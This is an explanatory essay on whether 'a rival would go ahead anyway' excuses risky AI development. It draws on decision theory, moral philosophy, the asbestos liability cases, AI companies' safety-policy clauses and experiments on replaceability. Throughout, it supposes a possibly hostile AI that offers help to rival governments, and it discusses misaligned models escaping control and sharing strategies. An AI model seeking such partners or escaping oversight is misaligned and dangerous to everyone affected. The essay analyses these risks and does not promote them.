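Restraint can slow rivals even if it doesn't persuade them. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to learn from and less advanced work to steal. Similarly, if A refused the AI's help, B's spies couldn't steal a copy of the AI from A's data centre or any weapons it designed there. This would help most if B had no other way to get them.

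### If B reasons as A does

Another argument for refusing doesn't depend on influencing B. It matters most when each side would accept the AI's help regardless of what it expected the other to do.

In a hypothetical contest between two evenly matched rivals, each counts defeat as a loss of 5 and catastrophe as a loss of 10. Each has a 50 per cent chance of defeat if neither enlists the AI. If one does, its chance of defeat falls to 10 per cent and the other's rises to 90 per cent. The risk of catastrophe is still 20 per cent if the AI has a partner and 5 per cent if it doesn't. If both rivals refuse, each has an expected loss of 3.0. If only one accepts, its expected loss is 2.5 and the other's is 6.5. If both would accept and the AI picks one at random, each has an expected loss of 4.5.

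Each side is better off accepting the AI's help, whatever its rival does. But if both accept, each loses 4.5, whereas each would lose only 3.0 if both refused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off.

Now suppose the two cabinets have the same information and reason in the same way, so they must reach the same conclusion. The only possible losses are then 3.0, if both refuse, and 4.5, if both accept. Each cabinet should therefore choose as if it were choosing for both, and refuse. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning "superrationality".

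The obvious objection is that one cabinet's choice does not cause the other's. The rival's ministers are in another building and may already have decided. If they have decided to refuse, accepting saves 0.5, and if they have decided to accept, it saves 2.0. People who stay away from doctors are healthier on average, but staying away doesn't make anyone healthy. Similarly, a cabinet's refusal may be a good sign about its rival's choice without changing that choice. Causal decision theory judges a choice by its effects, so it favours accepting. Evidential decision theory favours refusing, because it judges a choice by what one should expect given that one has made it.

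Philosophers still disagree about which theory is right, but even the evidential argument favours refusing in this example only if the rivals are more than about 73 per cent likely to make the same choice. (The resemblance to A's threshold for *r* is a coincidence.) A and B are poor candidates for matching choices, because A is losing with three months left and B is winning. Two governments that asked copies of the same AI model for advice would be better candidates.

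Vitalik Buterin (2026) makes a similar-sounding moral argument in *Contra Scott on SURA*. He appeals to the rule that people should treat others in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. He objects that Alexander's plan amounts to the good side speeding up because AI is dangerous, when each side may have equally good reason to think it is right. The rule doesn't assume that B will copy A or reason as A does. It could require A to refuse even if A knew that B would accept, so the argument does not depend on *r*.

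## Does refusal matter if any one of several factions could cause the disaster?

Apart from moral rules like Buterin's, the case for refusing looks weakest when B and C are both ready to accept, because any one of the three could then cause the disaster. An outcome is overdetermined when it has several causes, each sufficient to produce it. If three governments are each willing to give a hostile AI what it needs, each can truthfully say that its own refusal would prevent almost nothing.

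### Three developers

In an online discussion of marginal risk, a commenter imagined three AI developers, each with an independent 80 per cent chance of building an AI that could kill everyone. Whichever builds one first has a 10 per cent chance of having made it safe, and a safe AI would stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. The chance that all three fail to build one is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.008, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.992. The risk of doom is therefore 0.992 × 0.90, or 89.28 per cent.

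| Developers that withdraw | Risk that remains | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.28% | 0 |
| One | 86.4% | 2.88 points |
| Two | 72% | 17.28 points |
| All three | 0 | 89.28 points |

One developer's withdrawal changes the risk only if the other two both fail, which happens 4 per cent of the time. Otherwise somebody else builds the AI and runs the same 90 per cent risk. When the other two do fail, withdrawing removes the 72 per cent risk that this developer poses alone, so it lowers the overall risk by 2.88 percentage points (4 per cent of 72).

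All three developers can make this calculation and will get it right. But their three figures add up to only 8.64 points, which leaves more than 80 points that no single withdrawal would remove.

The gap is this wide because the risk is so large. If each developer had only a 1 per cent chance of building the AI, the total risk would be 2.67 per cent and one withdrawal would remove 0.88 percentage points, almost a third. The gap would be wider if the developers' chances were linked. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that current technology can produce such an AI, and that if it can, every developer who tries will succeed. The risk is then 72 per cent whether one, two or three developers try, so the withdrawal of one of the three would not reduce it.

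### Three ways to count one party's part

One way to measure a developer's share of the 89.28 per cent is by how much that figure would fall if the developer withdrew and the others carried on, which is 2.88 points. This is called the last-in difference because it measures what the developer adds when the others are already there.

An equal split gives each developer 29.76 points. In this example that is also the Shapley value, a method of division that averages what each developer adds on joining, across every possible order. The first to join adds 72 points, the second 14.4 and the third 2.88, and each developer is equally often first, second and third. If one of them had only a 40 per cent chance of building the AI, its share would fall to 14.88 points. Shares like these are a reasonable way to divide shared costs, such as those of a joint safety programme.

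The three developers' joint choice makes a difference of the full 89.28 points, which is the benefit of an agreement to stop.

A should use the last-in difference to decide whether to refuse the AI's help. Suppose the AI will help only one government, and both B and C are certain to accept if A refuses. The risk is 20 per cent if anyone enlists the AI and 5 per cent if nobody does, so the three governments together control 15 percentage points, or 5 each. On the weights used earlier, A should refuse if refusing removes more than 4 points. If A went by its 5-point share, it would refuse and give up the military advantage, but the risk would stay at 20 per cent because B or C would enlist the AI instead.

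In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) illustrates the same mistake with a flooded mine. A hundred miners will drown unless four people stand on a platform that raises a lift. Five people are available, and one of them could go elsewhere and save ten other lives. If they split credit for the rescue equally, each gets 20 lives, so the fifth person stays and those ten people die needlessly. An equal share can also be too low. If only four people are available and one could save fifty lives elsewhere, that person leaves because their share is only 25, and the hundred miners die.

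The last-in difference should include any effect that A's refusal has on the others. If one developer's withdrawal had a 10 per cent chance of leading the other two to withdraw, it would remove about 11.5 points on average, four times as much as before. Parfit adds that someone who has done the best he could on his own may still have failed to do what he ought, because he should have asked whether he belonged to a group that could do better together and whether he could persuade its members to do so.

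### George and the keener rival

These figures don't determine whether accepting would be wrong, a question philosophers have debated using a case much like A's. In his half of *Utilitarianism* (Smart and Williams, 1973), Bernard Williams describes George, a chemist with poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague can get him a job at a laboratory that works on chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he declines, the job will go to a rival who has no scruples and would pursue the research more zealously. In A's terms, the replacement probability is 1 and *b* is greater than *a*.

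Utilitarians judge acts by how much good they produce overall, and Williams thinks this implies that George should obviously take the job. He objects that this leaves out the idea that people have a special responsibility for their own acts that they don't have for other people's.

Williams accepts that the rival's work would in a sense be an outcome of George's refusal, but he distinguishes this from George making it happen. In his second example, a traveller named Jim comes upon soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. Their captain offers to free the other nineteen if Jim shoots one himself. Williams says that if Jim refused and the captain replied that this left him no alternative, the captain would be lying. Likewise, if A refuses and B enlists the AI, B's ministers will have made that choice themselves.

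Williams also objects that utilitarianism lets other people's aims determine what a person must do. On that view, George's duty to join a project he hates gets stronger if his rival is more eager to pursue it. Similarly, A's duty to enlist an AI it feared would get stronger as B became more reckless.

The argument from integrity applies better to a chemist like George than to a government. For Williams, integrity concerns the bond between a person's actions and his deepest commitments. He remarks that George's wife has some reason to care about George's integrity, whereas the captives have no interest in Jim's. The people the AI might kill are in much the same position as the captives. Williams also dismisses the effect of George's example on others, partly because George has no public role. Governments have one, so A can't ignore that effect.

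### Glover's reply

Glover (1975), in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, examines the excuse "If I don't do it, someone else will". He points out that it would justify working as a hired killer or running a gas chamber, since somebody else can always be found to do these jobs. But he also thinks acts should be judged by their consequences, which makes the excuse hard to dismiss, so he asks whether such acts really make no difference.

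People often mistakenly judge an act's effect against the size of the whole problem. Saving one person from starvation is no less valuable because millions are still hungry. The three developers would make this mistake if they dismissed the 2.88-point reduction from withdrawing because it is small compared with 89.28. With about eight billion people at risk, cutting the chance of everyone's death by 2.88 percentage points saves about 230 million lives on average.

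Another error is to treat very small harms as zero. Glover imagines a hundred bandits who each steal one villager's lunch, a plate of a hundred beans. The next week they have moral doubts, so each bandit takes one bean from every plate instead. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, but all the villagers still lose their lunch. Glover concludes that when harm is a matter of degree, each act counts for its fraction of the total, which he calls the principle of divisibility.

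He does not apply the principle to outcomes with a sharp threshold, such as elections, where a vote that doesn't tip the result has no direct effect on it. A's share of the harm therefore depends largely on whether the AI can serve several factions. If it can, each new partner adds to its access and to the risk, just as each bandit takes more beans. If the AI needs only one partner and three are willing, A faces a threshold, and under the principle A has no share of the harm.

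Even then, Glover thinks that side effects usually count against taking the weapons job. A scientist who declines can look for useful research that his rival would never have done. He may make weapons work less respectable among his colleagues, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job intending to work slowly, he will have to deceive his employer constantly, and the habit may spread to the rest of his life. A would face similar problems if it accepted the AI's help. For instance, A could hardly warn C about an AI that A was running in its own data centre.

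But Glover admits that side effects won't always be enough to justify refusing. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might do more good by taking the job. Glover thinks that refusing in such a case means keeping one's hands clean while other people suffer for it. He would admire a man who could not bring himself to shoot one captive to save nineteen others, but still think the decision wrong. He has less patience with a man who has read Williams and refuses in order to preserve his integrity.

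Glover also rejects the question "What if everyone did that?", which is close to Buterin's rule. If "that" means accepting when someone else would accept anyway, the question gives the same answer as looking at one act alone. If "that" is described without mentioning what others will do, acting on the answer can be disastrous. Glover's example is a state that disarms alone in a nuclear stand-off and is destroyed.

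### Acts that do harm together

Parfit agrees that an act's effect is the difference it makes, but denies that this is all that matters. Suppose two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him. Neither shot makes a difference, given the other. If only the effects of individual acts counted, neither gunman would have done wrong, which is absurd. Parfit concludes that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself.

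He defines the set as the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. This includes both gunmen and excludes bystanders. If A, B and C all enlist the AI, and any one partnership would have been enough to cause a catastrophe, all three act wrongly.

Parfit's principle is harder to apply when the AI helps only one faction. Both gunmen in his example fire, but here only A enlists the AI, although B and C would have done so if A had refused. If B was bidding against A for the AI's help, B has at least done something that could belong to the set of acts that together cause the harm. If A only predicts that B would have accepted, it is unclear whether the principle applies.

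A's reason for accepting may matter too. In another of Parfit's examples, one man gives a victim poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. A second man then kills the victim painlessly, as an unavoidable side effect of saving someone else. The second man would have left the victim alone if there had been no poison. Parfit says that only the poisoner harmed the victim and that the second man acted rightly. But if the second man would have killed the victim even without the poison, Parfit says that both did wrong.

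A and B may each say they would enlist the AI only because the other would. If both are sincere, either could have stopped the other from enlisting it by convincing the other that it would refuse. The disaster was then not overdetermined, and each refusal would have mattered a great deal.

### The consequentialist answer to Parfit

A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, can question the purpose of Parfit's principle. If refusing would save nobody and make A lose the war, telling A that accepting is wrong gives it a reason to make things worse. The principle also gives all three governments a reason to agree to refuse, but a consequentialist can recommend that agreement without the principle, because it would reduce the risk.

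A more recent consequentialist answer relies on probability. In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) considers acts that do harm when enough people perform them, even though no single act seems to matter. He argues that where there is a threshold, people rarely know that their own act won't cross it. Suppose a shop orders chickens 25 at a time. Most purchases change nothing, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25 more, so on average each purchase causes the shop to order one chicken.

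This argument partly works for the three developers. Each has an expected effect of 2.88 points because it might be the only one to succeed. But that is less than a tenth of its 29.76-point share of the harm, whereas a shopper's expected effect equals a full share. The shopper is as likely to be at the threshold as anywhere else, while the developers are probably well past it. And if each gunman knows that the other has already fired a fatal shot, probability gives neither a reason not to shoot.

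A is unlikely to be that certain about B and C, so by Kagan's argument it will usually have some reason to refuse. Parfit also warns against ignoring small chances when the stakes are high. He says nuclear engineers should not disregard a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people.

### The asbestos cases

English courts faced a related problem with workers who had breathed asbestos dust in several jobs. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services Ltd and Others* (2002), the House of Lords decided three such cases together. One concerned Mr Matthews, who had mesothelioma, a fatal cancer usually caused by asbestos. Three firms had exposed him to the dust. One could no longer be sued, and the other two admitted failing in their duty to protect him.

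Under the usual legal test, a claimant must prove that the harm would probably have been avoided but for the defendant's failure. Mr Matthews could not prove this against either firm, because scientists could not tell whose dust had started the cancer. The Court of Appeal therefore decided that neither had to pay. The Lords unanimously disagreed. Law Gazette's *Personal injury law* quotes Lord Bingham's view that a decision for the employers would "reflect no credit on the law".

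The employers' position differed slightly from the gunmen's. One firm's dust may have caused the whole disease. If so, proper care by that firm would have prevented it, but nobody could tell which firm it was. Everyone knows, however, that restraint by either gunman alone would not have saved the victim. In both cases, testing each party separately would leave none of them responsible.

The courts then had to decide how much each employer owed. In *Barker v Corus (UK) Ltd* (2006), the House of Lords limited each employer's liability to its share of the risk. The same year, as the UK Supreme Court later recounted, Parliament let mesothelioma victims claim the full amount from any one responsible employer. If one of the firms has disappeared, the victim loses that firm's share under the *Barker* rule, whereas under Parliament's rule the remaining employers have to cover it.

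Like the Shapley value, these rules divide a total among the parties. They can't be used to work out how much risk A's refusal would remove. But the law also separates whether an employer failed in its duty from whether that failure caused the disease. An employer that let its workers breathe asbestos had failed in its duty, regardless of what other employers did.

### Less risk or less wrongdoing

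A's ministers also need to work out whether refusing would lower the risk, which depends on what B, C and the AI would do. If it wouldn't, they still need to decide whether accepting is wrong, which depends on moral arguments such as Williams's and Parfit's.

Whatever A's reason for refusing the AI's help, it still has to prepare for the risk from B, which is already connecting the AI to its factories. A minister convinced by Parfit may overlook this and assume that refusing has made the world safer. Even if refusing removes no risk, it doesn't follow that accepting is innocent, though another minister may conclude that it is.

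Accepting can be right even when refusing would lower the risk. In the earlier example of exclusive help, refusing removed 3 points of risk, but accepting was still better by A's weights because A valued the help more than that reduction.

Anyone who thinks accepting is wrong in itself has to say how much A should sacrifice to avoid it. Williams gives no general answer, and he does not insist that Jim refuse to shoot. If B would be much more careless with the AI than A, A's refusal of exclusive help would put everyone in greater danger, including people who had no say in the decision.

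## How have AI companies used the claim that rivals would go ahead anyway?

AI companies have argued publicly that rivals would go ahead anyway, in the safety policies that set out what protections a model needs before they train or release it. Williams and colleagues found thirteen organisations with such policies in October 2025. At least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, openly or by implication, to how much risk their models added relative to competitors' models.

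A developer's choice differs from A's, mostly in ways that weaken the argument. A decides whether to enlist an AI that already exists, and if the help is exclusive, accepting it keeps the AI from B. A developer that goes ahead adds a new model without removing its rival's. That is closer to the case in which the AI can serve several factions, where A's refusal reduced risk by 11 points instead of 3. A developer can also shape a model's abilities and, less reliably, its aims, whereas A can limit only the AI's access. And a developer decides again with every new model, so small concessions can add up.

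One difference in the developers' favor is that a company that stops developing AI may lose the money, staff and influence it could have used to make other companies' AI safer.

### From stopping a rival to keeping up with one

Anthropic published the first of these policies, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". Williams and colleagues recount that this required a "clearly bad actor" to be building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent unless it was stopped, and AI to be useful in stopping it. Even then, Anthropic would loosen the restrictions only in consultation with governments.

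In October 2024, Anthropic replaced this with a wider clause. If any other developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic said it might lower its own safeguards because the risk it added "would be small". It promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and to press the US government to regulate.

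The two clauses rest on different arguments. Under the 2023 clause, Anthropic would have taken a risk to remove a greater one. Under the 2024 clause, it no longer had to show that lowering its safeguards would stop anybody. A would be relying on the 2023 argument if it enlisted the AI to prevent a catastrophe that B is about to cause, and on the 2024 argument if it enlisted the AI because B will probably cause one anyway.

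In 2023, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had proposed stricter wording, which Karnofsky (2026) quotes in *responsible scaling policy v3*. Under it, a company could carry on only after exhausting other ways of preventing the danger from its rivals. It would also have to tell its staff, board and the authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its own work was no longer safe.

### The promise to pause

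Despite the escape clause, many people believed that Anthropic had promised to stop, alone if necessary. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. The policy argues that what matters to society is the risk from all developers together. It says that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It adds that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

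The 2024 clause stated only that Anthropic would add little to the danger. This argument implies that a pause could make the world more dangerous, so it needs more evidence. Anthropic has to show that its rivals are careless, and that its place at the front makes the industry safer by more than its models add to the danger.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept its existing protections in the first group and put security strong enough to stop hackers backed by major states in the second.

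Anthropic also made three promises that depend on competitors. First, if it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained or until it loses its lead. Second, if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match their precautions and delay if necessary. Third, if a competitor adopts a much better safeguard whose burden Anthropic could also bear, it will make a significant effort to catch up, though not necessarily by delaying.

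Anthropic's promise to delay while it is in the lead is consistent with the replacement calculation, because *r* is low when no rival is close behind, so restraint removes most of the risk. But Anthropic can now go ahead when it is uncertain, since it has to delay only if it has good evidence about its competitors, and it admits that it will often lack this information. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe this as a change of baseline. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could lower them if others did less. It now starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if others strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

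Later versions have not restored the promise. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause even when the policy doesn't require it. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the latest on 2 December.

### What Anthropic must show before using the argument

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that the risks from the company's own systems are "relatively lower" in light of "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems".

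Both phrases can mislead. A company's risk may look low next to a rival's and still add a great deal to the total, as with the eleventh careless virus laboratory. A rival's risk is unavoidable only if the company can't change it. If a pause, a warning or a campaign for regulation might make the rival more careful, part of that risk is avoidable, and treating all of it as fixed understates how useful the company's restraint is.

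Anthropic has attached several safeguards to this kind of argument. It says it will acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds only a limited amount to the total. If it finds that industry-wide risk is high and justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk analysis, it must also set out what it knows about competitors' models and precautions, how that affected its decision, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

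If the analysis plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors, must approve the report, as must the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy. This makes it harder for a few executives under pressure to accept the argument without proper scrutiny. But Anthropic itself decides whether the industry's risk is high and whether the argument played a major role, and no level of absolute risk automatically stops the company.

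Anthropic has recently argued its case on misalignment without pointing to rivals. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes eight main claims, none of them about a competitor. They include that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. A could use claims like these to argue that enlisting its AI was safe, whatever B did.

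### The clauses of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

Williams and colleagues collected the wording that other companies were using in October 2025. OpenAI's clause, from April of that year, had the most conditions. If another developer built or released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could adjust its own safeguards. It would first have to rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

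Staying ahead of the least careful company slows the decline in standards but doesn't prevent it. If the least careful company drops from 50 to 20 on some scale of protection, OpenAI could drop from 80 to 21 and still keep that part of its promise.

In February 2025, Google DeepMind said its adoption of its safety measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September. It still said that some measures have much less social value unless the whole industry uses them, and that it might adjust its security for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security.

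Meta's February 2025 policy included the comparison in its definition of danger. A model reached the "critical" threshold only if a particular catastrophe would not occur without that model. Taken literally, this is the but-for test that Mr Matthews could not meet in the asbestos cases. If two models could each help terrorists make the same weapon, neither would be critical, because the terrorists could use the other. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

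### What a company must know about its rival

To use such a clause properly, a company has to establish three things, and Williams and colleagues find serious obstacles to each.

A company that wants to lower its safeguards because of a rival's model must show that the model has crossed the dangerous threshold. Companies struggle to establish this even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stronger protections without having determined whether the model needed them. To judge a rival's model, a company may have to rely on marketing or on tests that it can't compare with its own. If it overestimates how dangerous the rival's model is, it may lower its safeguards in response to a danger that doesn't exist.

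A company that makes this claim must also show that the rival's safeguards are weaker. Companies keep some safeguards secret, and outsiders can't always detect them by using the model. Two companies may also get equally good protection from different methods. Companies seem to lack rigorous ways of measuring how well their own safeguards work, let alone anyone else's.

Finally, it must show that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk. Whether it can show this depends on the kind of danger.

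If one company already offers a model that would help a terrorist make a biological weapon, a second company's safeguards make no difference only if the terrorist knows about the unsafe model, can switch to it easily and would gain nothing by using both. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold, because models with different strengths can do more harm together than either can alone. For accidents, such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice, the harm grows with the number of people who use poorly protected models, so a second such model adds to the harm.

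The companies' argument that rivals would go ahead anyway is weakest for loss of control. A terrorist may need only one unsafe model, but each misaligned model is a separate source of danger, so Williams and colleagues think a second one could double the risk. Escaped models might even exchange code and strategies.

A short formula shows how bad rivals must be before they excuse much. If rivals' models together carry a risk *R*, and a company's own model carries an independent risk *p*, the company adds

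*p*(1 − *R*).

With *p* at 1 per cent, the company still adds half a percentage point when *R* is 50 per cent, and its contribution falls to a tenth of a point only when *R* reaches 90 per cent. Amodei argues in his November essay that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developer trains it and whether the developer will hold it back. If he is right, a company's own precautions matter however careless its rivals are.

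The formula leaves out any improvement the company's model makes to the safety of rivals' models, for example by helping to catch them misbehaving, and any pressure the company's progress puts on rivals to hurry. Anthropic's argument for version 3.0 depends on the first effect being larger than the second.

### How standards slip

Even companies that measured marginal risk perfectly could end up with lower standards. Williams and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. In a "race to the bottom", one company abandons a precaution and the others quickly follow to avoid a competitive disadvantage, so the least responsible company sets the standard for all. In the other, standards fall slowly as each company accepts a small increase in risk and nobody notices how much the increases add up to.

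The slow route depends on a moving baseline. The 2025 paper *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* distinguishes comparison with a world before AI from comparison with a world that already contains risky models. Only the post-AI baseline rises with every risky release.

Suppose the yearly chance of a devastating biological attack was 1 per cent before AI, and each new model adds 0.2 percentage points. Suppose also that every company's rule allows it to release a model that adds no more than 0.25 points to the risk at the time.

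| Model released | Yearly risk afterwards | Increase over the previous model | Increase over the world before AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.2% | 0.2 points | 0.2 points |
| 5th | 2.0% | 0.2 points | 1.0 point |
| 10th | 3.0% | 0.2 points | 2.0 points |
| 20th | 5.0% | 0.2 points | 4.0 points |

All twenty models pass, although the risk has grown fivefold. A 2 per cent ceiling on total risk would have stopped the sixth model. There was no risk of AI takeover before AI, so the increase over the pre-AI world equals the absolute risk.

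A bad standard can also persist after the company that started it has reformed, because companies compare themselves with their competitors. Suppose company X removes its safeguards and the yearly risk rises from 1 to 3 per cent. Companies Y and Z point out that terrorists can already use X's model, so they remove their own safeguards too, and the risk stays at 3 per cent. If X then restores its safeguards, the risk doesn't fall, because terrorists can still use the other two models. Y and Z can each say, correctly, that its own safeguards would be pointless while the other has none, so the risk will stay at 3 per cent until they act together.

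The post-AI baseline becomes a problem when it is the only limit on a long series of decisions, though none of this makes it wrong for a single decision like A's. Other industries also compare new systems with existing ones, but usually to keep standards up. Williams and colleagues mention a European transport principle that a new system must be at least as safe as the best existing ones. They find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

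### Karnofsky's defence

Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of these policies and later led the work on version 3.0 at Anthropic, thinks the old promise was harmful. He has an obvious interest in defending the change, but his argument doesn't depend on the claim that Anthropic's models would add little risk.

He argues that if one company paused, others would probably not follow. Some companies close behind the leaders would see the pause as an opportunity rather than a warning, so he rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma. He also thinks that a proposal to stop racing is more credible when it comes from the leader, so a company that wants a pause imposed by law may do better to stay ahead. On this view, *r* is close to 1 and a refusal would do little to lower it.

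Karnofsky doubts that a pause would alarm governments into acting, because the company might be in what he calls the "grey zone", where it can't show that a risk is low but also can't convince others that it is high. In May 2025, Anthropic strengthened its protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models wouldn't help novices produce chemical or biological weapons. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thinks a company that paused on entering the grey zone would look deluded and lose credibility for later warnings.

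His other main complaint is that the promise distorted Anthropic's judgement. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced the company to stop, so it was under enormous pressure to find that the model had not. He doesn't think it made any unreasonable calls, but he felt the pressure. Some of the required protections were also out of reach. He saw no plausible way to secure models against state-backed thieves within about two years without pausing, possibly for years, or slowing down almost as much.

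Karnofsky concedes that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it would pause alone, that pausing alone may one day be right, and that society can't leave safety to the companies. He also credits the old policy with making Anthropic much better at stopping users from tricking its models into helping with weapons. He says this worked because the goal was ambitious but achievable.

He says Anthropic's promises about competitors are so limited because it is very hard to know what precautions competitors take, and often even how capable their models are. This counts against the companies' clauses, because if Anthropic knows too little to promise to match its rivals, it also knows too little to be confident that its own models add little to the risk from rivals' models.

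His prediction that other companies would not follow is also less certain than it may look, because no leading company had tried a long pause. Anthropic's six-week delay later in 2026 was too short and limited to test that prediction.

### Would a broken promise be worse?

Williams and Freund at first disliked version 3.0 but came to see it more favourably. They compare three things Anthropic could have done. It could have kept its promise and paused, but then it would have fallen behind and, in its own view, lost its ability to do safety research. It could have kept the promise and later used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its marginal risk was small even if it wasn't. Or it could have dropped the promise, explained why, and offered more openness in return. They prefer the third option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment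 the company would not follow.

Their judgement depends heavily on their belief that Anthropic was unlikely to pause anyway. If there had been a 30 per cent chance that the company would keep its promise to pause, dropping the promise would have been a real loss. They acknowledge that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a credible sign that the company took the danger seriously, because it would have required a sacrifice. Publishing a report that acknowledges high risk but justifies release would attract much less attention.

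When a leading company says openly that it won't stop alone, it can also make its rivals less likely to stop. They have more reason to expect that others will go ahead, and they would use that expectation to justify going ahead themselves. Eleven other companies had adopted policies like Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund worry that some will weaken their own commitments without becoming more open in exchange.

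Anthropic could have reduced these drawbacks without promising to pause. Williams and Freund suggest minimum spending or staffing for its safety goals, and board approval for every model above a certain capability level. They also think a company that blames a collective problem should campaign harder for rules that would solve it.

Later events offer a weak test of Karnofsky's claim that assessments would become more honest without the promise. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a 10 November filing in which Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI research that doubles the pace of AI progress. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had seen in current ones. Under the old policy, saying so would have had much worse consequences for the company. But the declaration may have come late. METR's *Review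 of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, yet found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

Anthropic uses the same threshold to define a "highly capable" model, so its promises about competitors may soon matter. If such a model is imminent, Anthropic has promised to delay when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or when its competitors have all shown they can contain theirs and it needs time to do the same. Neither promise requires it to wait if a careless rival is close behind.

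## When is "someone else would accept" an excuse?

A company may have good reason to carry on if a careless rival is close behind, and A may have good reason to accept the AI's help if B is eager for it. Both arguments are also convenient for anyone who has already decided to go ahead. The claim that someone else would accept is an excuse when the people making it would have made it whatever the evidence showed. Economists have studied how the claim changes what people do, mostly in cases where the sums of money were small and the harm fell on someone who wasn't present.

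### Mice, vaccines and flights

The University of Bonn's *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013) describes an experiment by the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech, in which several hundred people chose between money and the life of a mouse. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise all have died, so the study saved many of them. Some people decided alone. Others bargained with one partner or in a larger market, and a mouse died whenever they struck a deal. In *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* (2024), Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman report that in this experiment 45.9 per cent would have a mouse killed for €10 when they decided alone, compared with 75.9 per cent in a market.

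Falk suggested that traders tell themselves someone else will buy or sell if they don't. But traders also shared the guilt with a partner, saw other people trading and had several chances to give in. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir replicated the main result, ran further tests and concluded that repetition, rather than the market, caused the change.

*Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) came closer to isolating the effect of being replaceable. In its main experiment, 124 people each decided alone whether to save one mouse or take €10 and have it killed. Another 128 people decided simultaneously in groups of eight, with eight mice per group. Everyone who took the money got €10, and one taker was enough to kill all eight mice. The share who took the money was 46.0 per cent among people deciding alone and 58.6 per cent among those in groups. Every mouse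 in every group died.

Most people in the groups seem to have weighed their choice much as A's advisers do. If *p* is the chance that the seven others all save the mice, then saving them is worth it only if

*p* × (value of eight mice) > €10.

Someone who puts *p* at 10 per cent has to value the eight mice at more than €100 to refuse the money. The less people thought their choice would matter, the more often they took the money. Falk and colleagues estimate that only about 9 per cent would have taken it if each had decided alone about all eight mice.

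People weren't deceiving themselves here, because the mice in their group would have died anyway. A second experiment, with 481 people, offered a choice between keeping €10 and giving €15 to a charity for children with cancer. When people chose alone, 39.7 per cent kept the money, compared with 58.3 per cent in groups of eight, where one person keeping the money cancelled the whole €120 donation. People in groups greatly overestimated the chance that their own choice would decide the outcome, so in A's terms they set *r* too low. Observers with nothing to gain made similar estimates.

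Being replaceable can also affect people when it gives them no reason to act differently. In *How noise shapes social choice* (Hoechtl, Ludwig and Sandroni, 2024), people decided how much to give, but some of the time a default outcome would take effect regardless of what they chose. The default should have made no difference, since their choice mattered only when the default did not apply. But when the default was likely enough, generous people gave less, even if the default was selfish.

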